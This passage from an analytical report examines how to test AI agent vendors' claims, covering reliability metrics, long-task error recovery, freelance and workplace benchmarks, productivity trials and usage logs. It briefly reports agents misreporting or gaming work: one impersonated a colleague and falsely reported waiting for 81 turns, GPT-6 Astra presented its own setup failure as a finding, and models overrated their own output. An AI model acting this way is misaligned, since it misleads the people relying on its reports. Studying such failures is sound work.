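Vendors' figures can also be lower than those based on benchmarks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on tasks like those in METR's original set. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal data from OpenAI and Google with forecasts based on METR's chart. Faisal reports that Naam put the 80% horizon in real use at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The forecasts were roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

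The title of Naam's article overstates this evidence. The forecasts came from converting scores on a general index of AI capabilities into time horizons, so the comparison doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But a large gap is plausible, because real requests are often vague and depend on knowledge the agent doesn't have. An agent would probably fall short of its benchmark figure in a buyer's office.

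### Using benchmarks to test a vendor's claims

Benchmarks work best for refuting broad claims. If a vendor says that its agent does "the entire job" of a salesperson, and the agent cannot take down an email address in a fair test, the claim is false, even if the benchmark covers only part of the job. A benchmark can also refute a claim that an agent is the most accurate on a particular test, as long as the tester gives each product a suitable scaffold and the same budget.

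A good benchmark score can't confirm that an agent will complete the same share of a buyer's tasks. Suppose an agent resolves 95% of simple requests and 30% of disputes. It would score 88.5% on a benchmark with nine simple requests for every dispute, but would resolve only 62.5% of cases at a company where half are disputes and half are simple requests. High scores don't guarantee work of a professional standard, either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, even though two of them top Epoch AI's capabilities index.

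A benchmark run without human help shows what the agent can do alone on the tasks tested, but not whether the vendor's staff quietly step in when real customers use the product, as prosecutors say Nate's contractors did. A completion score is even weaker evidence of safety. The agent in the laptop example would have received full marks for a perfect spreadsheet even if it had sent the firm's confidential price list to a stranger while preparing it, unless the grading script also checked its outgoing messages.

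## Repeated runs and the measurement of reliability

Most benchmark scores are averages, which don't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks repeatedly, and both succeed 70% of the time. Agent A always succeeds on seven of the tasks and always fails on the other three. Agent B has a 70% chance of success on every task. A company can predict which tasks Agent A will fail and plan around them, but it can't do this with Agent B.

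A tester can tell the two apart by running each task several times. *τ-bench* (2024), the paper behind the tau-bench customer-service test, introduced pass^k for this purpose, defined as the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of $k$ separate runs, averaged over the tasks. If a tester runs a task $n$ times and $c$ of the runs succeed, the estimate for that task is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of all groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded. For example, four successes in five runs give a pass^2 estimate of 6/10.

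Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different measure, outcome consistency:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{(2p_1-1)^2 + (2p_2-1)^2 + \dots + (2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $p_1$ is the share of runs of the first task that succeeded, and so on. A task adds 1 to the sum if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly.

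| Measure, with many runs | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 70% | 17% |
| pass@5 (at least one of five succeeds) | 70% | 99.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |

The names pass^5 and pass@5 are easy to confuse, and a vendor that quoted pass@5 would make Agent B look nearly perfect. Outcome consistency can also mislead, because an agent that fails every task every time scores 1. Measuring it accurately takes many runs. With only five per task, some of Agent B's tasks would look consistent by luck, and its expected consistency score would be about 0.33 instead of 0.16.

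### Real agents fall between the two

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent test of this kind, from a project at Microsoft, in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They wrote 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, and internal IT and HR support. In each task, the agent talks to a simulated user and changes records in a database, and a program then checks whether it made the right changes and no others. They ran every task 20 times with each of 18 models.

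| Model | Average success | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 is 9 points behind Claude Opus 5 on average success but 30 points behind on pass^20. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on average success but second on pass^20. A buyer who needs the same result every time could easily choose the wrong model by looking at the averages.

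Claude Opus 5 is much more like Agent A than Agent B, despite the fall from 66.5% to 47.5%. If it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would be about 0.03%, but it did nearly half of the tasks correctly 20 times in a row. METR's data show a similar pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, all the runs succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the runs were independent.

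Agents fail consistently on some kinds of task. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get a single task right on all three attempts. Retrying such tasks helps little, but a buyer who knows about them can avoid assigning them to the agent.

pass^k is still an average over tasks, as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out. If an update fixes two tasks and breaks two others, pass^k may not move at all, although a customer who relied on the two broken tasks would certainly notice. The paper recommends comparing repeated runs task by task, which a buyer can do only if the vendor shares the results for each task.

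### Four dimensions of reliability

Reliability involves more than succeeding repeatedly under identical conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems, and identified four dimensions of reliability. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | What the tester measures | Calculation |
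|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Mean over tasks of $(2p-1)^2$ |
| | Actions (two metrics) | Similarity between runs in the types of action and in their order |
| | Resources | $e^{-CV}$, where $CV$ is the average of standard deviation divided by mean for cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions (one metric each) | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
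| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Probability that a success had a higher stated confidence than a failure |
| | Brier score | $1-\frac{1}{T}\sum(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is stated confidence and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$ | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
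| | Harm, $S_{\text{harm}}$ | 1 minus the average severity of the breaches, among tasks that had any |

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and states 70% confidence after every task is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which work to check. An agent that stated 90% after each success and 80% after each failure would have perfect discrimination but poor calibration. Once a company had worked out what threshold to use, it could use that agent's confidence to send the doubtful cases to staff.

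The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured only by the Brier score. Safety has a separate score, $1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the average because an agent can behave well 99% of the time and do catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%, which high scores on the other measures would hide. They are right, but the safety score has the same problem. An agent that broke a rule in 1% of tasks, with the greatest possible severity each time, would still score 0.99. Buyers should ask for the number of severe breaches and a description of each.

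### The experiments

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, whose questions require web browsing, calculation and reading files, and 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. The researchers dropped the other 24 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

Each model did every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also had another model reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations. They made tools fail at random and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

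Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved only a little. The gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA, perhaps because GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong. The dimensions also moved differently:

- **Consistency** remained low. Agents often failed on tasks that they had solved in another run. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied a lot.
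- **Robustness** to tool faults and changed formats was close to the maximum for most models. Rewording the instructions did more damage, and how much varied widely between models.
- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Newer models, especially Anthropic's, stated confidence levels closer to their real success rates. On GAIA, though, they got no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some recent models were worse at it.
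- **Safety** improved, with far fewer breaches in the newest models. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach on tau-bench.

The result for tool faults may overstate the agent's reliability. In the paper's pseudocode, the testing software makes a tool call fail 20% of the time but then retries it up to three times for the agent. If the tests ran that way, only about 2% of calls would have returned an error to the agent.

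Four of the 15 models are later additions. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same researchers maintain, reports that all four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The update also fixed two problems. Agents could find some of GAIA's answers in their files or online, and the original formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The general trend remained after both corrections.

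### Whether reliability has lagged behind accuracy

Outcome consistency deliberately leaves out accuracy, so that researchers can study consistency by itself. On the tracker, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while the top-ranked agent succeeds on 74.6% and has an outcome consistency of 0.83. A buyer would find these two agents completely different, because the weaker one is mostly consistent at failing. The widely repeated finding that reliability has improved much less than accuracy therefore does not mean that agents are hardly more dependable than in 2024, though it is easy to misread that way. For somebody who wants the work done every time, pass^k is the better measure because it counts only consistent success.

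The accuracy and reliability scales are also hard to compare. Accuracy on the tracker runs from 16.7% to 80%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. But reliability has less room to improve, because even a poor agent can score fairly high. An agent that succeeds at random half the time and always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.75, and its robustness could be 1. The Brier score also rises with accuracy. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence scores 0.91, even though its confidence is the same for the tasks it got right and the tasks it got wrong. Part of the small gain in reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy.

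A review of an earlier version on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the paper but objected to the equal weights. A bank would care far more about broken rules than about varying costs, and the paper gives little guidance on choosing other weights. The reviewer also questioned the use of self-reported confidence and an AI judge, and asked whether correlated metrics count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and add that they tested only one scaffold per benchmark. They also minimized variation in the models' answers where the settings allowed, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

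A buyer can avoid having to choose weights by not calculating an overall score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting each metric separately and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. This seems better for most purchases, because a high score for robustness does not make up for wrong refunds.

Another objection is that agents will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point. On some tasks, though, agents are now fairly close. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had five versions of OpenAI's Codex agent repeatedly try to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, and the more accurate ones tended to be more consistent. This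 is partly arithmetic, since an agent that averages 93% can't score below about 0.74 on outcome consistency, however its failures are distributed across tasks.

These agents were highly accurate but not predictable. Their stated confidence averaged only 32%, well below their accuracy, and was no better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. A company that sent every low-confidence result to a person would have paid staff to check mostly correct work.

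### How errors compound over long jobs

A long job gives an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the agent has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, chance of completing 50 steps. That chance drops below half at 69 steps and to 13% at 200. To complete 50 steps 99% of the time, the agent would need to succeed at each step about 99.98% of the time.

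Agents, however, can notice and repair their mistakes, as people do. Kwa and colleagues found that newer models were much better at adapting after a mistake than GPT-4, which tended to repeat the failed action. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), the agent hit an error, then diagnosed and fixed it, in between 39% and 44% of the successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. Multiplying step success rates would have counted all of those runs as failures.

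These were successful runs, though, so they don't show how often repair works. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) followed 1,122 runs that contained a mistake and found that 69.5% never recovered and about 30% did. If 30% of the runs with a mistake recovered in the 50-step example, the success rate would rise from 61% to about 73%. If 90% recovered, it would rise to 96%. An agent's recovery rate can therefore matter as much as its error rate.

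Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on whether it receives any sign of the mistake. In the survival simulation *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit errors, such as a rejected command, but struggled with long sequences of steps when no error message prompted them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) put agents back into the middle of their own failed runs, in computer workflows of more than 60 steps, and gave them no hints. GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of these states and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. Most of the original mistakes were bad decisions that produced no on-screen warning. These recovery rates are probably lower than in ordinary work, because every state came from a run that had failed.

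*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, the log contained information that contradicted a mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that information. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

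A separate checker that reads the log could catch many such errors, as Wang and colleagues suggest. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that models don't reliably correct their own mistakes without help, and that success depends increasingly on the software around them. Two products built on the same model could therefore perform very differently on long tasks. A buyer can ask whether the agent checks that a record has changed before it moves on.

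Independence is the other doubtful assumption. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that work together unless there is evidence that they fail independently. Two agents built on the same model may well misread the same instruction.

METR's data can be used to test the assumption for single agents. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposed that agents fail at a constant rate. If so, an agent is as likely to succeed at a task four times in a row as to succeed once at a task four times as long. The task length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs should then be a quarter of its normal time horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3. Agents may become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or each step may be harder in longer tasks.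 METR's data can't distinguish these explanations, because they record only whether the agent finished.

Zhao therefore ran an experiment with a chain of simple calculations. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there. When the task continued to step 48, it got the same 24 steps right in only 573. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. A small model doing arithmetic is very different from a commercial agent, but the result is a good reason not to predict performance on long jobs by multiplying up the success rate on short ones.

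### What repeated runs cost and what they leave untested

Repeating every task multiplies the cost of a test. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* says that the first version of the reliability study, with 14 models, took over 500 benchmark runs. Li and colleagues needed 10,140 attempts per model. At just under $2 per run, the price Kapoor and Stroebl paid on other benchmarks, those attempts would cost about $19,000 per model. A vendor that advertises reliability can afford this, but it is a lot for a small company comparing three products. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) notes that the cost is especially high for complex tasks, which are often the ones where a buyer most needs to know how reliable an agent is.

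Cheaper tests leave a lot of uncertainty about each task. If an agent succeeds in five runs out of five, its true success rate on that task could still be as low as 55%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Twenty successes out of twenty raise that figure to 86%. A buyer can save money by repeating only the tasks where a failure would be expensive. (A later section covers how many cases a buyer's trial needs.)

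Even twenty perfect runs are evidence of reliability only for the requests and conditions tested. The simulated users in the Microsoft project's test cooperate and never change their minds. Rabanser and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks, and recommend repeating tests at intervals because software, data and tools change after the agent goes into service. Li and colleagues restore the database before every attempt, which is necessary for a fair comparison. In a real office, errors can stay in the records, so an agent that enters a wrong address on Monday may send a parcel to it on Tuesday.

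## Tests on paid work and trials in workplaces

Programs grade most of the tests covered so far. A program can check a database record or a sum, but it can't reliably recognize a good logo. Some researchers therefore give agents work that people have been paid to do, and ask human graders whether a client or employer would accept the result. Others run trials in which employees do some work with AI tools and some without. Testing an agent working alone helps show whether it can replace staff, while a trial of employees with AI tools mostly shows whether the tools make them faster.

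### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark made of 240 real freelance projects in 23 categories of work, including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The team, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, bought most of them from freelancers on Upwork as samples of past work. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The team keeps 230 projects private so that models can't learn them in training.

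An agent receives the brief and the files and works without help. Three graders then compare its deliverable with the professional's, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's by this standard. The team first tried detailed checklists, but a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish.

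In the first results, from October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Agents delivered empty files, an 8-second video instead of an 8-minute one, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Graders found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, logo and advertisement design, report writing and interactive charts.

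The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* has since reported much higher scores, which Import AI (2026) dates to July 2026.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects accepted, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

With 240 projects, the margin of error puts Fable 5's true rate between about 12% and 21%, so luck can't explain the rise. Some press coverage, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1%, probably from an earlier version of the same results. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since July, which would probably score higher.

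The rise is only partly due to better models. For the July results, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when the task needed one. It also added a second agent that criticized the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that the critic improved the results because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. Buyers whose agents have no such critic can expect worse results.

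### How far to trust the automation rate

Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because graders easily agree when nearly all the work is bad. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of the deliverables would agree about 95% of the time. The graders' written reasons are better evidence that the early failures were real, since a defect such as a corrupt file leaves little room for personal judgment.

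Some features of the design may push the rate down. The graders knew which deliverable was the professional's, so any prejudice against AI could have affected their decisions. The team also audited every deliverable the graders had accepted, which can remove false successes but can't add real ones that the graders missed. A second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either, because some of their work would fall short of the original.

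The choice of projects raises the agents' results in some ways and lowers them in others. The researchers left out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, which would probably be harder for an agent. But they also left out back-end programming, which graders can't easily inspect in a web browser and which agents do relatively well.

Human grading is slow, so the Center tried to replace it with an AI judge that opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. It tuned the judge on older models until the judge accepted about 3% of their work, as human graders had. But the judge accepted far more of newer models' work than human graders did: 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8.

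One of GPT-5.5's deliverables shows how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, untextured 3D model and then produced a good-looking picture with an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to discover this. Vendors that use AI to grade their own agents' work could unintentionally overstate their success rates in the same way.

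### What an accepted project costs

An automation rate of 15.8% could still save a client money if attempts were cheap. The 240 projects cost about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. If Fable 5 succeeded on projects of average price, trying it on all of them would save money only if each attempt cost less than about $95, including the cost of checking the result. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, though it set this limit so that most projects would finish below it.

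The true break-even point is probably lower, because agents may succeed more on the cheap projects. Manus's six accepted projects were worth $1,720, or about $287 each. It completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money. But a client who knew which projects suited the agent could do much better than one who tried it on everything.

The graders took 11.4 minutes on average to check the work, compared with a median of 11.5 hours to do it. However, they had a professional's finished version beside them. A client who has only the agent's version might need much longer to notice, for example, that a floor plan has the wrong dimensions.

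The Center found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer, so giving the agent only the short jobs doesn't work here, and METR's time horizons are a poor guide to this kind of work. Agents can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

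Epoch AI ran a narrower test of whether agents could do the work of its own staff. Its researchers know what they would accept from a colleague, while outside graders would have to guess. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got roughly the same context as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

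*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a test of AI models on Epoch's own tasks. For each task, staff wrote down what they would require of a human employee, then scored each model by the share of these requirements it met. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

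That score doesn't mean that the models did 65% of the job, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, which would have misled anyone who trusted the report, however well the rest of it was written. Fable 5.1 made a graphic that was too crowded to read easily, although it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow.

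In November Hong reported on newer models, none of which met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and this was a record when Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief*. The two models roughly tie on that index, so a company that relied on it alone would have had no reason to expect a difference between them.

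The gap may differ elsewhere, though. There are only about a dozen tasks, so two or three of them could account for most of the gap. All the tasks also come from a single research organization with high standards for its charts and writing.

Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, which is below the standard for staff but still good enough for Epoch to pay for. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also ranked their own output above better work by people, which is another reason to expect inflated scores when a vendor lets a model grade its own work.

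No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch excluded a task that agents could usually do. Hong and colleagues say they removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The result fairly describes the remaining tasks, but agents do more of Epoch's work than a count of zero suggests.

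### GDPval and blind comparison

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives much higher figures. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Experts in the same occupation compare a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which is which. The usual headline figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

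The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied just under half of its comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that its own GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9%. GPT-5.2 had an automation rate of 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

Much of this difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval mostly asks for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models produce well, while many of the freelance projects require 3D models, video or sound. The freelance projects also took people more than twice as long on average as the tasks in earlier benchmarks. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both benchmarks in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and judged that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole digital professions, because the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task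 is, find the right files and ask colleagues what their manager wants.

The standard is also easier to meet, because in a blind comparison the model only has to match one professional's attempt. If both reports contain an error that would make a manager send them back, one can still win, whereas Epoch's graders would fail both. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win or tie at least half the time, so parity is around 50% on GDPval, compared with 100% on Epoch's scale. But blind grading prevents prejudice against AI from lowering the score, so it may be fairer to the model than the Remote Labor Index, as well as more lenient.

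A count of wins and ties also doesn't measure how bad the losses are. Suppose an agent wins 71 of 100 comparisons and loses 29. If the 29 losing deliverables are only slightly worse than the professionals', the agent could be very useful. If five of them would lead a client to file the wrong tax return, somebody has to check all 100. A vendor that cites GDPval as proof that its agent can do 71% of a profession's work has misunderstood the figure.

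### METR's trials with developers

An agent that can't finish a job alone may still help the person doing it. To measure this, researchers need to assign similar work at random to be done with or without AI, then compare the results. If employees choose when to use AI, they will probably use it on the tasks where it helps most.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

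Tasks with AI took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The National Advertising Division's objection to Microsoft's productivity claims also concerned the difference between perceived and actual productivity.

The slowdown was not strong evidence about programmers in general. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been small. These developers also knew their code very well, which left less for an AI to add, and their projects had high standards that the AI's code often didn't meet. The result about perception is probably more durable, since newer models don't make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

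METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on the time taken in either group.

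METR considered these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. Those were presumably the tasks on which AI helped most, so leaving them out would have lowered the estimates. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but could no longer use this design to measure by how much.

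Citing the 19% slowdown as a fact about current agents therefore understates their usefulness. But the later trial doesn't support vendors who claim to double output, either. Trustworthy measurements will become harder to get as fewer people agree to work without AI.

### Gains in customer service and office work

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found a clearer gain at a company that gave 5,172 customer-support workers an AI assistant. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The company introduced the tool to different groups at different times, so the researchers could compare workers who already had it with those who didn't. This method is weaker than random assignment, but the large number of workers and the detailed records partly make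 up for that.

The less experienced and less skilled workers improved in speed and quality. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so it could suggest good answers to newcomers but had little to offer workers who already gave them. This fits METR's first trial, in which the participants were experts on their own projects.

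*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month randomized trial of 7,137 employees at 66 companies, some of whom received an AI tool built into their email, meeting and writing software. In the second half of the trial, employees who used the tool spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no change in the amount or mix of other tasks the employees did. Saving two hours a week benefits an employee, but it doesn't allow a company to eliminate that employee's job.

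### Why the studies disagree

The same agent could do well or badly in any of these studies, depending on what is measured. In an invented example, an agent writes 100 reports. In blind comparisons, 60 match or beat a professional's report. Only 20 are good enough to send out unchanged, but an editor can repair another 50 in less time than it would take to write them. A vendor could advertise 60%, a sceptic could cite 20%, and an office that used the agent for drafts could truthfully report that it saved time on 70%.

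The date of the model also matters, but it explains only part of the results. The customer-support assistant helped workers even though it used a GPT-3-family model from before ChatGPT, while the much stronger models in METR's first trial slowed people down. A year or two of progress can matter less than how much the worker already knows, how easily they can check a suggestion and how serious a mistake would be. Progress matters a great deal on the Remote Labor Index, where nobody helps the agent and the best automation rate rose more than sixfold in about nine months.

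### Claims to replace staff

None of these results supports a general claim that an agent can replace a professional. Fable 5 failed on more than four in five freelance projects, and each was a single commission with a written brief and all the files supplied. A job also includes deciding what to do next, dealing with other people and noticing when a brief is wrong.

Productivity gains are also weak evidence for such a claim. If support workers resolve 15% more issues per hour and the number of issues stays the same, the company needs about 13% fewer hours of work. A large call center could cut jobs as a result, but it would still need people for the other 87% of the hours, and the 15% gain depends on workers choosing which of the assistant's suggestions to use.

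Companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that is quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count is based on what employers said. Some may have handed the work to agents, but others may have cut jobs because they expect agents to improve, or may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. A vendor therefore can't use these announcements as evidence that its product does the work.

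Agents could also displace more work than these tests imply. A small shop that wouldn't pay $200 for a logo may be happy with a mediocre one for $5, and a company can redesign a job so that an agent does the routine parts and fewer people do the rest. A buyer checking a claim about a particular job can ask the vendor to list the job's tasks and report, for each one, what share of the agent's work an employer accepted unchanged and how long people spent checking and repairing the rest. An agent would pass this test on Epoch's charting task, but Epoch still needs its designers.

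## Records of agents in use

Researchers chose the tasks in most of the tests described so far, whereas logs from agents in ordinary use cover the work customers give them. These logs can show how long an agent runs before a person steps in, who approves its actions and which jobs people abandon. But nobody controls the conditions, and the logs rarely record whether the work was good and omit anything people did outside the software.

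### Anthropic's study of its own users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of records. The first comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The second is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file) by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not link these calls into sessions. Its staff could not read the records for privacy reasons, so Claude classified them.

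The study measures the length of Claude Code's turns, which end when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Turn length is a poor substitute for the human intervention rate because a turn of any length can end in success or failure. A vendor could also truthfully advertise that its agent "works alone for 45 minutes" when only one turn in a thousand lasts that long.

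By default, users have to approve each of Claude Code's actions. New users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people watching for trouble instead of checking every step. This seems right, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. A low interruption rate can mean very close supervision, since a user who approves every step has little reason to interrupt.

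Some interruptions do not indicate a failure by the agent. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks.

Among the agents built by other companies, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. But it can't see whether its customers' staff review the work afterwards, so the true figure could be higher. Both percentages are shares of actions rather than jobs, so 200 edits to a file in one job count as 200 actions. Nearly half of the calls came from software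 engineering.

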